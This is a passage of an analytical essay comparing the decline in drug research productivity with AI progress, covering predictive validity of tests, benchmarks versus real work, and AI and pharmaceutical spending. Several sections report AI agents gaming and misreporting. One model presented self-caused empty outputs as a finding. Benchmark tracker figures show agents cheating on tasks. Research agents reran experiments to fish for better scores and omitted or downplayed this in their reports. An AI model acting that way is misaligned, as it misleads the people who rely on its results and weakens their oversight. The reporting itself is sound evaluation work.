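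A higher threshold *y*ₜ also means more screening. At 2.33 standard deviations, only the top 1% of candidates pass, so the company has to screen about 100 for each one it advances. At 3.09, it has to screen about 1,000. A strict regulator or a cheap, effective older drug raises *r*ₜ, which makes good candidates rarer. The same laboratory test then appears to get worse, although it hasn't changed.

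If one candidate in 100 is good, the formula gives these success rates:

| Correlation with outcome | 10,000 screened per pick | 100,000 per pick | 1 million per pick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 12% | 15% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 46% | 57% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 67% | 79% |

Suppose a company screens 10,000 candidates per pick with a test that has a correlation of 0.3. Screening a hundred times as many would raise its success rate from 12% to 19%, while improving the correlation to 0.4 instead would raise the rate to 21%. The paper's best-known result is that raising the correlation by 0.1 can offset a hundredfold increase in screening. With a correlation of zero, the success rate would stay at 1% however many candidates the company screened.

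However, a hundredfold is the upper end. If only one candidate in 100,000 is good, a company that screens 10,000 candidates for each one it picks, at a correlation of 0.5, succeeds 0.45% of the time. Raising the correlation by 0.1 increases this to 1.0%, and so does screening ten times as many candidates. Screening a hundred times as many increases it to 2.0%. Quantity matters more here because a small search will rarely contain a good candidate.

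### Picking the best of n

A simpler rule provides a check. Suppose the company screens *n* candidates and takes the one with the highest score. On average, a candidate's real outcome is *ρ* times its test score, so

expected quality = *ρ* × expected maximum of *n* scores

The expected maximum is 2.51 standard deviations for 100 candidates, 3.24 for 1,000, 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.86 for a million. With a correlation of 0.5, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the expected quality from 1.25 to 1.93. A company that kept screening 100 would need a correlation of 0.77 to do as well. Under this rule, the hundredfold increase has the same effect as raising the correlation by 0.27, nearly three times the equivalent rise in the 2016 result.

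The two answers differ mainly because the searches start from different sizes. Going from 100 to 10,000 candidates raises the expected maximum by 53%, but going from 10,000 to a million raises it by only 26%. An extra 0.1 of correlation is also a larger proportional improvement to a weak test than to a good one. For a company that already screens 10,000 candidates at a correlation of 0.4, screening a hundred times as many has the same effect as raising the correlation to 0.4 × 4.86 ÷ 3.85, or 0.505, which matches the 2016 result.

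The threshold rule also agrees with the simple rule on small searches. If one candidate in 100 is good and the correlation is 0.5, screening 10,000 candidates per pick instead of 100 raises the success rate from 13% to 35%. Screening only 100 but raising the correlation to 0.77 gives 34%. The two rules disagree only when good candidates are very rare. If one in 100,000 is good and the company screens 100 per pick, even a perfect test can succeed no more than once in 1,000 picks, and an average does not show that limit.

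The simple rule also shows how high-throughput screening could have achieved so little. Choosing from 1,000 compounds at a correlation of 0.6 gives an expected quality of 1.94, and choosing from a million at 0.4 gives 1.95. If the move from whole animals to single proteins lowered the correlation by that much, it cancelled the benefit of screening a thousand times as many compounds. Nobody knows the true correlations, so this shows only that the explanation is numerically possible.

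### Tests in a row

Real drug development uses several tests, each of which is meant to improve the mixture of good and bad candidates:

good-to-bad ratio after a test = ratio before × (share of good candidates that pass ÷ share of bad ones that pass)

If there is one good candidate for every 1,000 bad ones, a test that passes half of the good and a twentieth of the bad improves the ratio tenfold, to one to 100. Three such tests would bring it to one to one, but they would reject seven in eight of the good candidates. The later tests would also have to catch bad candidates that the earlier ones missed.

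That last condition is hard to meet with mediocre tests. *When Quality Beats Quantity* considers a case where the top tenth of candidates pass each test and the top tenth are truly good. One test with a correlation of 0.9 finds a good candidate for every 14 screened. With two tests at 0.7, finding one takes 33 candidates, and with three at 0.6 it takes 70. The single test still has the higher success rate.

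Adding a test can even lower the success rate if its results closely match those of the previous test but do little to predict the outcome. A company can easily make this mistake because the first screen appears to work when compounds that pass it also do well in mice. But both tests may mispredict the effects in people in the same way.

A set of tests is more useful when the tests have different faults. Scannell calls this "uncorrelated wrongness" and gives it as a reason for co-founding Etheros, a company that works on degenerative brain diseases. Its compounds had protected nerve cells in 12 placebo-controlled, double-blind studies of monkeys, rats, mice and pigs with very different injuries. As a co-founder, Scannell is not a neutral judge of those compounds, but the statistical argument is sound, because errors tend to cancel out only if they differ from test to test.

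### Why poor tests survive

Scannell and Bosley argue that good tests fall out of use because they work. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure identified drugs that helped people. Once those drugs became cheap generics, companies lost interest in the diseases and had no further commercial use for the models. The poor models, for diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancer, stayed in use because they did not find the drugs that would have made them redundant. The average validity of the tests in use could therefore fall over the decades without any single test getting worse.

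This also makes the low-hanging-fruit problem more specific, since the fruit that ran out would be diseases with good laboratory models rather than molecules or ideas.

Better models could reverse the decline, but the rewards for building them are weak. Once a company publishes early human results, rivals learn which target works and can make their own drugs against it without paying for the model. Scannell points to cancer, where about 1,500 compounds were in human trials in 2018 based on models that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate. Staff who admit that their models are poor risk losing their programmes. In universities, an exciting false result can help a career more than years spent checking whether mice respond to drugs as people do.

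Throughput, by contrast, is easy to count and report to managers. Scannell and Bosley suspect that most researchers would consider a tenfold increase in throughput large, but a 0.1 change in correlation too small to distinguish from noise.

The main objection to this argument is that a company usually cannot measure a test's predictive validity before it needs to rely on the test. This requires many drugs with known effects in people, and a disease that nobody can treat has none. Even for a treatable disease, the estimate can be imprecise, since an observed correlation of 0.5 across 20 drugs has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77. Reliably distinguishing a test with a correlation of 0.5 from one with 0.6 would take about 760 drugs for each test, or fewer if both tests used the same drugs. Only about 1,000 approved drug molecules exist for all diseases combined.

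Scannell and Bosley accept that most estimates will be educated guesses. They recommend trusting experienced scientists' judgement, stating the conditions in which a model is valid, and calibrating models against standard sets of known drugs. These suggestions are sensible but would not reveal a difference of 0.1. The objection also weakens predictive validity as an explanation for Eroom's law. If the only sign that a model is poor is that the drugs it selects fail, blaming the failures on poor models is as circular as blaming them on a shortage of easy discoveries.

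### Benchmarks and real work

AI developers get feedback much faster than drug companies do, but a benchmark score is still only a decision variable. Customers care whether the model does useful work, which the score may not predict. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and set the difficulty to distinguish new models from old ones rather than to compare models with people. Developers also sometimes train models specifically to do well on a benchmark.

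To try to measure the gap, Epoch AI's staff gave models tasks from their own jobs, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and graded the results by the standard they apply to employees. In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

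Results were better on clearly defined tasks such as coding. Epoch removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on its first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in which none of six models met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, but on Epoch's own work Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. One would expect such a gap if many of the index's benchmarks share the same faults, like a chemical screen and a mouse test that mispredict a drug's effects in people in the same way. But one organisation's work and a single pair of models are far too little evidence to estimate a correlation.

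Over longer periods, benchmark progress does carry over into real work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and that Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%. The newer tests also used better software around the models, which may account for some of this gain.

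A benchmark can therefore separate this year's models from those of two years ago but be little help in judging which of two current models is better. A developer choosing between two versions of its next model needs only the second comparison, where the correlation may be low.

### When the search exploits the test

In Scannell and Bosley's model, more screening may achieve little but never does harm, because the test's correlation with the outcome is fixed. AI training can lower that correlation. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards answers a grader accepts. If the grader accepts some wrong answers, training makes the AI produce more of them, and the grader's acceptance becomes a weaker sign of a good answer.

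The security company Gray Swan measures something close to this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which records how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The scenarios are designed to test for cheating, so the rates in ordinary use may be very different. The difference between the two Gemini models suggests that a high rate is avoidable. But if an automatic grader misses cheating, a developer that selects models only by their scores could easily pick one that cheats often.

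AI agents that do research can exploit a test more simply, by repeating an experiment until it gives a good number. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a new training method. The target was the improvement human researchers had achieved in a recent paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method produced no improvement, and Sol's achieved 15% of the human gain after the evaluators allowed for its slower training and excluded improvements that came from luck.

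Both agents had repeated almost identical training runs and used the best scores. Under the best-of-*n* rule, if the runs differ only by chance, the best of 20 will score about 1.9 standard deviations above average even though the method is no better. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its final report. Sol didn't mention them in its report. The evaluators had to check every result themselves.

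Newer models whose training data probably included the paper also fell short of its result, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle. The experiment covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye say that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

### Judging research proposals

A laboratory could avoid many wasted experiments if an AI model could tell good ideas from bad ones in advance. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts about which proposal was better 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

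These figures can be converted into predictive validity. If two sets of scores follow the normal distributions that Scannell and Bosley assumed, the chance that they rank a random pair in the same order is

P(same order) = ½ + arcsin(*ρ*) ÷ π

Agreement of 60% corresponds to a correlation of 0.31, and agreement of 77% to 0.75. By the best-of-*n* rule, the model's choice from 10,000 proposals would have an expected quality of 0.31 × 3.85, or about 1.2. A person with a correlation of 0.75 would do as well choosing from 11 proposals. An AI system that can write thousands of proposals overnight gains little from doing so if it also has to choose among them.

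The calculation is rough because it uses only 92 pairs. The model's 60% could easily be 50% or 70%, which would put its correlation anywhere from zero to 0.59. The reference is also expert opinion rather than research results, and experts may agree with one another about ideas that turn out to fail. Newer models have not clearly improved. In a rerun that Sarah Wang reported in November 2026, two scored near chance and one scored below it. In Epoch's test, models showed a related weakness, preferring their own output to better human work.

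### Where AI feedback is sound

Some kinds of AI work have a nearly perfect test. A proof checker, for example, is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A model can make a million attempts at a theorem, and if one passes, mathematicians can rely on it even if all the others fail. Brute force works well here because false positives are almost impossible. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended and decide which theorems are worth proving.

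Prediction loss is also hard to fake, as long as the text is new to the model, because the right answer is the token that came next. Using scaling laws, developers can forecast the loss of a large training run from much smaller, cheaper ones. Drug companies have no test as good for most untreated diseases. But loss measures prediction, and it tracks useful work less closely, as Ivanov's comparison of open-weight models showed.

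Feedback on open-ended work is closer to a poor animal model. It may take months to learn whether a research plan is promising or a legal strategy is wise, and an automatic grader can reward an answer that merely looks convincing. The best tests may also yield less over time, as they did in drug research. Developers will probably first exhaust the gains on tasks that a program can check, and each later gain would then need more attempts and more human checking. This is an inference from the history of disease models, and no study has yet measured whether AI tests are becoming less valid.

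AI developers have two advantages that could prevent a similar decline in research productivity. They can keep a good test private and profit from it, whereas a drug company's human trials reveal its target to competitors. They can also see how a model performs in real use soon after release. Drug research was most productive when doctors could try compounds on patients early, a slow and often unethical method that showed directly how the compounds affected patients. For most office work, trying a model on the real task harms nobody as long as a person checks the result.

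Developers can pay for a valid test of a finished model much more easily than for a valid test at every step of its training. If an expert charges $100 to grade a piece of work, comparing two finished models with 10,000 grades costs $1 million, which a large developer can easily afford. Reinforcement learning can require millions of graded attempts, and ten million would cost $1 billion at the same price.

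## The growth of drug research budgets and of AI spending

Drug companies' profits let them keep buying robots and compounds for decades without finding more drugs. Managers responded to problems by adding staff and money because research had always been profitable and a large budget brought status. Scannell and his co-authors called this the throw-money-at-it tendency.

AI companies face the same temptation on a larger scale. If their spending grew more slowly, the effect on AI progress could range from almost none to a near halt, depending on why each gain has become more expensive.

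### Why profitable research becomes expensive

Suppose that in a hypothetical field, the most productive $1 billion of yearly research finds ten drugs, the next $1 billion finds five, and a third finds two. If each drug earns $300 million, the first two billions are profitable, but the third loses money because its drugs cost $500 million each. Companies therefore spend $2 billion and find 15 drugs at an average cost of $133 million. If higher prices or wider insurance coverage then double what each drug earns, the third billion becomes profitable and companies spend it too. The average cost rises to $176 million, even though drugs have not become harder to find.

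Competition can push spending further. If companies will find 20 drugs a year however much they spend, and each drug is worth $100 million, rivals have a reason to keep joining until together they spend nearly $2 billion. If each drug is worth $1 billion instead, they will spend up to $20 billion on the same 20 drugs.

Scannell sees "gold-rush economics" of this kind in cancer research. He told Lubroth that high US prices have attracted so much money that many drug candidates are aimed at the same few targets, and that failure rates have arguably risen as a result. He would be surprised if the average company in the field earned a high return, though he has not seen a proper analysis.

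AI also has a gap between average and marginal cost. An older summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that raising a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million raised the pass rate of the programs it wrote from about 65% to 75%. A $1 billion model would apparently reach only 80%. Each extra percentage point costs $9 million in the first step and $180 million in the second. CSET added that shrinking gains may still justify rising costs, and that record pass rates had already beaten these forecasts because people found better ways to use existing models.

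### Sixty years of returns on drug research

According to Scannell, the drug industry's net income was about twice its R&D spending in the early 1960s but is now less than its R&D spending. Research budgets therefore grew by more than twice the factor that profits did.

Returns were well above normal until about 2000, but Scannell thinks that in recent years they were probably below the cost of capital, the return investors could expect elsewhere at similar risk. Returns could have fallen because high profits attracted more spending, or because the science became harder. The earlier decades do not show which explanation is right, because rising earnings may have pulled up the cost of a drug, or costs may have risen for other reasons while companies dropped every project that could not earn enough to cover them.

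Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* estimates the internal rate of return on research spending at 20 of the largest drug companies. This is the yearly interest the spending would earn if the sales forecasts for the companies' late-stage drugs came true. The average fell from 7.2% in 2014 to 1.2% in 2022, then recovered to 7.0% in 2025.

Most of the recovery comes from GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite, and from related combinations. Excluding them, the return fell from 3.8% in 2024 to 2.9% in 2025. The median company's return was only 4.0%. Obesity drugs made up 1% of the forecast value of late-stage drugs in 2022 and about 25% in 2025, and Deloitte describes a "bubble" effect. These are forecasts, so a price cut or an unexpected side effect in this one class could erase much of the improvement.

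Companies have spent more as forecasts have improved, perhaps in response. Seventeen of the 20 companies raised their R&D budgets in 2025, while the number of late-stage drugs fell by 4.6%. Deloitte's estimate of the cost of developing a drug, including failures, rose by a fifth in one year, from $2.23 billion to $2.67 billion. The fall in the number of drugs accounts for only about five percentage points of that increase.

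### What happened when drug companies cut back

If extra money was buying little, cutting it should have done little harm. The years after 2010 provide a rough test. In February 2011 Pfizer announced it would close most of its research site in Sandwich, England, and cut its R&D budget from over $9 billion in 2010 to between $6.5 billion and $7 billion in 2012. In PhRMA's surveys, member companies' total R&D spending fell from $50.7 billion in 2010 to $48.6 billion in 2011. After inflation, spending in 2014 was still slightly below its 2010 level and more than a quarter below where growth of 8% a year would have taken it.

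New drug approvals did not fall after the cuts. The FDA's main drug centre approved an average of 36 new drugs a year from 2011 to 2015, compared with about 24 a year in the previous decade. Companies had paid for much of the work on those drugs before the cuts, so later years are a better guide to their effect. From 2016 to 2022 the average was 45.

This is good evidence that the industry could stop increasing its budgets for a few years without losing approvals, but weaker evidence that the earlier money was wasted. Small companies with their own investors took over part of the work, and 61% of the late-stage drugs in Deloitte's sample now come from outside the large companies. The kinds of drugs companies developed also changed in those years, so the approvals before and after are not quite comparable.

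### The bill for AI in 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to company figures Fortune reported in October. That is about 1.8 times their 2025 total, which Tom's Hardware put at about $410 billion. By late October, those four and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web, which includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

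Most of this AI spending pays for chips, buildings and power, and the owners use much of the capacity to serve customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that some of the money also goes towards future capacity and the upkeep of existing systems. The total is a poor measure of research spending, but it limits how much computing researchers can get.

Growth at this rate cannot last long. Four more years at 1.8-fold would raise annual spending from $740 billion to nearly $8 trillion, about a quarter of today's US economy. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated in June that capital spending at the five companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would need savings, loans or money from new shareholders to cover the difference. The leading AI developers have grown even faster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power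 increased about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. A developer's computing power can grow faster than the world's supply only until the developer has most of that supply.

Investors became more nervous in the autumn. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, according to The Next Web, and 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip stocks fell by a quarter over October and November. Reuters linked the November fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and new limits on data centres after the Democrats' election victory. Lower share prices can affect research budgets indirectly by making new money more expensive to raise.

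*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the company's stock market filing that it had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations and $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. Paying extra for speed is a mild form of throwing money at a problem, because paying more for the same research computing raises the cost of a gain, however hard the research is.

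The company has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion. Sacra's *Anthropic* reports that $69.8 billion of this is due in the 12 months after September, about $447.5 billion before 2031, and nearly all the rest by 2045. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. Payments and accounting costs do not match exactly, but the contracts suggest that spending will grow at least 1.8-fold over the next year.

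Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic must pay these bills even if its customers leave. Customers had contracted for only $13.8 billion of future revenue by the end of September. But Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit, enough for two years of payments at the coming year's rate. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded in August, before the autumn fall in share prices, that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading developers' computing.

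### How much of it pays for research

Only an AI company's research spending can produce the next capability gain. Epoch AI has estimated how spending divides between research and other uses at Anthropic and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. The Anthropic figures come from press reports and are less certain.

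| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Computing for R&D | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing to serve users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff and other | 30% | 43% | 38% |

Anthropic's spending on research computing alone equaled about 90% of its revenue in 2025. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the drug industry spent about a quarter of its revenue on all R&D in 2019. AI research has therefore depended far more on outside investors than drug research has, though that is changing quickly. By the third quarter of 2026, all of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, including the portion used to serve customers, cost 58% of its revenue.

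The published total for Anthropic's computing costs does not show how the company now divides its computing, but it does show that serving users takes a smaller share of revenue than in 2025. That year, serving took about 60% of revenue. At that rate, it would have cost $10.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than the whole computing bill. The decline leaves a larger share of revenue for research or profit.

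Even within research, little of the money pays for training the models that companies release. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* puts the share at roughly 12% for MiniMax, excluding its video models, about the same as for OpenAI. The rest goes on experiments, training data and unreleased models. Much of that work is necessary, just as most drug spending goes on candidates that fail. But several leading developers run their experiments separately and keep many results secret, so they probably pay for some of the same failures, as drug companies do when they pursue the same target. Companies that follow the leaders should be able to avoid many of those experiments. Epoch AI found that MiniMax's spending fits this idea and Z.ai's does not, but three companies are too few to settle the question.

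A developer whose total budget stopped growing could protect research for a while by giving it a larger share. But when costs rise 2.5-fold a year, doubling that share offsets only about nine months of cost increases.

### What slower spending would do to AI progress

In this illustrative example, one gain is a year of progress at the old pace. Suppose spending and the cost of a gain have both risen 2.5-fold a year, close to the measured growth in training costs, so each year's budget pays for one gain. Suppose growth in spending then drops to 1.5-fold a year.

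If the cost of a gain goes on rising 2.5-fold every calendar year, each year's progress is 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 0.6, times the previous year's. Counting from the last full gain, total progress approaches

1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

Developers would achieve only one and a half further gains, however long they continued, even with budgets growing 50% a year.

Cost may instead rise 2.5-fold with each gain. Slower progress then slows the rise in cost as well. After *n* gains the cost is 2.5^*n* times its starting level, and after *t* years spending is 1.5^*t* times its own. In the long run the two grow at the same rate, which gives

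*n* ÷ *t* = ln 1.5 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 0.44

Progress falls to 44% of its old pace and stays there.

| | Gains if cost rises each year | Gains if cost rises with each gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Year 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Year 3 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Year 5 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Total after 5 years | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Total after 10 years | 2.5 | 5.6 |

METR's long-run trend, in which the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months, illustrates the difference. If cost rises with each gain, the doubling time lengthens to about 16 months. If cost rises each year, the doubling time is 12 months in the second year, 19 in the third and 54 in the fifth. In that case, the tasks models can complete never become more than about 20 times as long as at the start.

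Past AI costs cannot show whether costs rise 2.5-fold with each gain or 2.5-fold each year, because the two are the same while developers make one gain a year. They differ only when spending growth changes.

### Which causes work by the calendar

The history of drug research includes both kinds of cost growth. The cautious-regulator problem comes closest to costs that rise with time alone, because the public can become less tolerant of risk whether or not companies discover anything. Wages can also rise regardless of discoveries.

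The low-hanging-fruit problem fits the second version because easy discoveries run out as researchers make them, not as time passes. Drug research also loses good disease models through progress, since successful drugs make those models redundant. The scaling laws support the same version for AI, because they relate a given fall in an AI model's loss to a multiple of computing, regardless of how many years that takes.

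Competition from cheap predecessors is harder to classify. Drug patents expire on set dates, so generics would have kept arriving for over a decade after discovery stopped. Cheap AI models follow the leading ones within months. If developers stopped improving their best models, the cheap ones would soon catch up, and there would be little left to copy. This competition would therefore track gains more closely in AI than it did in drugs.

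The throw-money-at-it tendency fits neither version, because the cost of a gain rises and falls with the budget. If companies find 20 drugs a year whatever they spend, slower growth in spending only slows the rise in cost per drug. The stall in drug budgets after 2010 looked more like this than like either column of the table. AI cannot work entirely this way, because extra computing predictably lowers a model's loss. But if developers are duplicating experiments and paying extra for computing at short notice, the first spending cuts would slow their progress less than the table suggests.

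### Cheaper computing and AI researchers

The 2.5-fold rise in the cost of a gain is measured in dollars and already includes the 30% yearly fall in chip prices, so the computing needed for each gain must have risen about 3.57-fold (2.5 ÷ 0.7). If it keeps rising with each gain, cheaper chips reduce the slowdown, because prices keep falling even when developers progress more slowly. Spending that grows 1.5-fold a year then buys about 2.14 times as much computing as the year before (1.5 ÷ 0.7), and progress settles at ln 2.14 ÷ ln 3.57, or 60% of the old pace, instead of 44%. In the calendar version, falling chip prices make no difference unless they start to fall faster.

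Computing prices could fall faster if the whole industry cut back, because chip makers and data centre owners would have to compete harder for customers. During the boom, by contrast, Anthropic paid more for computing at short notice. Cheaper computing alone is unlikely to reduce total spending. Axios observed in April that costs were falling sharply but use was growing even faster.

Newer chips and software also make computing more useful for running AI agents, which matters most if agents do the research. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing could do about 1.8 times as much of this work.

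The value of AI-assisted research depends on whether it lowers the cost of a gain once or makes that cost rise more slowly. Suppose AI assistance halves the cost once. If cost rises with each gain, developers get about three quarters of a gain sooner and then progress at the same 44% as before. If cost rises each year, developers get three more gains instead of one and a half, but progress still dies out.

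Slowing the rise in cost does much more. With spending growing 1.5-fold, progress would continue at 58% of the old pace if each gain made the next one twice as expensive instead of 2.5 times. If the multiple fell to 1.5, progress would not slow. Anthropic appears to be counting on something like this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core plan as "closing the loop", so that AI improves AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. But AI systems that do research also need chips, and a developer that had to slow its spending would have fewer chips for this work than it had planned.

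## Cancer and rare-disease drugs and the end of the decline after 2010

The long rise in the cost of a new drug stopped around 2010, the last year covered by the data in the 2012 paper that named Eroom's law. The number of new drugs per billion dollars has since recovered slightly and levelled off, partly because companies moved towards cancers and rare diseases with a known genetic cause, where a small trial can show whether a drug works. However, the typical new drug now suits fewer patients, so a simple count of new drugs can mislead. A simple count of AI gains could mislead in a similar way, because some of the most striking have been in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

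### The forecast in the 2012 paper

Scannell and his co-authors predicted that their law would fail within five to seven years, because research budgets had stopped growing, the FDA might count copies of biological drugs as new, and the cancer drugs then in trials looked better than earlier ones.

They were right about budgets for a few years. Real spending stalled until about 2014, and when spending is flat, even a constant number of approvals stops the ratio from falling. Spending then rose again, and the Congressional Budget Office put members' spending in 2019 at $83 billion, about 40% more than in 2010 after inflation.

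The prediction about copies was wrong. Manufacturers grow biologics in living cells, so a rival can't reproduce one exactly and instead has to show that its version is highly similar and works as well. The FDA calls such a version a biosimilar and doesn't count it as a novel drug. It approved 81 biosimilars between 2015 and 2025, including 18 in 2025. Counting those 18 would have raised the 2025 total of novel drugs from 46 to 64.

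Many new cancer drugs did reach the market. SCI's *The FDA approved these 46 new drugs in 2025* lists cancer and cardiology as the most common fields among that year's approvals. It is less clear that the average candidate got better. *The endless frontier?*, a study of more than 50,000 drug projects from 1990 to 2017, found that failure rates had recently fallen at every stage of human trials while companies concentrated on cancer. But those rates cover all diseases, and Scannell notes that cancer candidates still fail more often than those in almost any other major field. Companies may have got more cancer drugs approved mainly by testing more of them.

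### The size of the change

In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Michael Ringel, Scannell, Mathias Baedeker and Ulrik Schulze returned to the data and found that the downward trend had ended around 2010. On *Journal Club*, a venture capital firm's podcast, Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020) noted the irony that the original data ended just where the trend turned. Scannell, a co-author of both papers, calls the improvement modest compared with the earlier decline.

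The table gives a rough estimate of the change after 2010. PhRMA's surveys show spending of $50.7 billion in 2010 and about $101 billion in 2022. The table converts these figures to 2019 dollars and divides average approvals by them. It uses averages because yearly counts vary too much to use alone (22 in 2016 and 59 in 2018).

| Year of spending | Members' R&D, 2019 dollars | Approvals a year | New drugs per $1 billion |
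| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | $38 billion | 24 (2001–2010) | 0.63 |
| 2010 | $59 billion | 24 (2001–2010) | 0.41 |
| 2019 | $83 billion | 45 (2016–2022) | 0.54 |
| 2022 | $89 billion | 47 (2021–2025) | 0.53 |

If Eroom's law had held, the figure for 2022 would have been about 0.16, so companies got more than three times as many drugs for their money as the old trend implied. They still got slightly fewer than in 2000 and far fewer than in 1950. PhRMA's membership changes over time, so small differences between the rows are unreliable.

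Approvals have stayed high since. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 by 9 October, as many as in all of 2025. Laafon's *FDA New Drug List 2026* (2026), an unofficial tracker, lists 57 by 24 November, two short of the 2018 total. One good year is weak evidence about the trend, particularly without a figure for what companies spent.

In his 2026 interview with Lubroth, Scannell said that the ratio had "bumped around flat" since 2010, so it had stopped falling but had not begun to rise. That fits the last two rows of the table. But *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, a biotech investor's essay in The Century of Biology, cites Scannell for the view that the law "has steadily continued". Drugs are still expensive, but the law would have continued only if the ratio had kept halving.

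Costs at the largest companies have kept rising. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* puts the average cost of bringing a late-stage drug to launch at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025. General inflation accounts for nearly half of that growth. Without it, costs rose about 3% a year, well below the 8% of Eroom's law. Deloitte's sample leaves out the smaller companies that now do much of the early research.

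### Crizotinib and the value of knowing whom to treat

Crizotinib, a lung cancer drug from Pfizer, shows how genetic information can make a trial smaller. In 2007 Japanese researchers reported that some lung tumours carry a fusion of two genes, EML4 and ALK, which produces a protein that keeps the cells dividing. About 4% of patients with the most common type of lung cancer have an ALK fusion. Pfizer was already testing crizotinib in people because it blocks another protein, MET, but it also blocks ALK.

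Researchers tested the tumours of about 1,500 patients and found 82 who had the fusion and could join the trial. Crizotinib substantially shrank the tumours of 57% of them. In August 2011 the FDA approved the drug based on two trials with 255 patients in total and no comparison groups. The approval came only four years after the discovery of the fusion, whereas *Biotech questions* (2024), a biotech writer's list of open problems, puts the usual wait between finding a target and having a drug at 20 years or more. Pfizer was lucky to have a suitable molecule in trials already.

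A later trial, PROFILE 1007, randomly assigned 347 patients with the fusion to crizotinib or chemotherapy. Tumours shrank in 65% of the crizotinib group and 20% of the chemotherapy group. Detecting a difference this large requires only 15 patients per group, by the same formula that gave 15,700 per group for the cholesterol drug anacetrapib.

Now suppose Pfizer had not known about ALK and had enrolled everyone with the same type of lung cancer. Suppose also, generously, that crizotinib worked as well as chemotherapy in the 96% without the fusion. The response rate in the crizotinib group would have been

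0.04 × 65% + 0.96 × 20% = 21.8%

The difference from chemotherapy shrinks from 45 percentage points to 1.8, and detecting it takes about 8,000 patients per group, over 500 times as many. In reality, crizotinib does little for most patients without the fusion, so it would have done worse than chemotherapy in this trial, and Pfizer would probably have abandoned it.

If 4% of patients are suitable, finding 30 of them means testing about 750 tumours, which adds to the cost of a trial but is far cheaper than treating and following 16,000 patients. Actual trials also need more than 15 patients per group to measure side effects and how long the benefit lasts. In PROFILE 1007, the cancer typically started growing again after 7.7 months on crizotinib, compared with 3.0 months on chemotherapy.

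### Genetics, subsidies and easier approval

Ringel and colleagues attributed a large part of the change to genetic information. According to Scannell's summary, it lets researchers match a disease mechanism with the patients who have it, and often gives them laboratory models with better predictive validity. *Future prospects for human genetics and genomics in drug discovery* also credits genetics, first in rare diseases and cancer and more recently in some common diseases.

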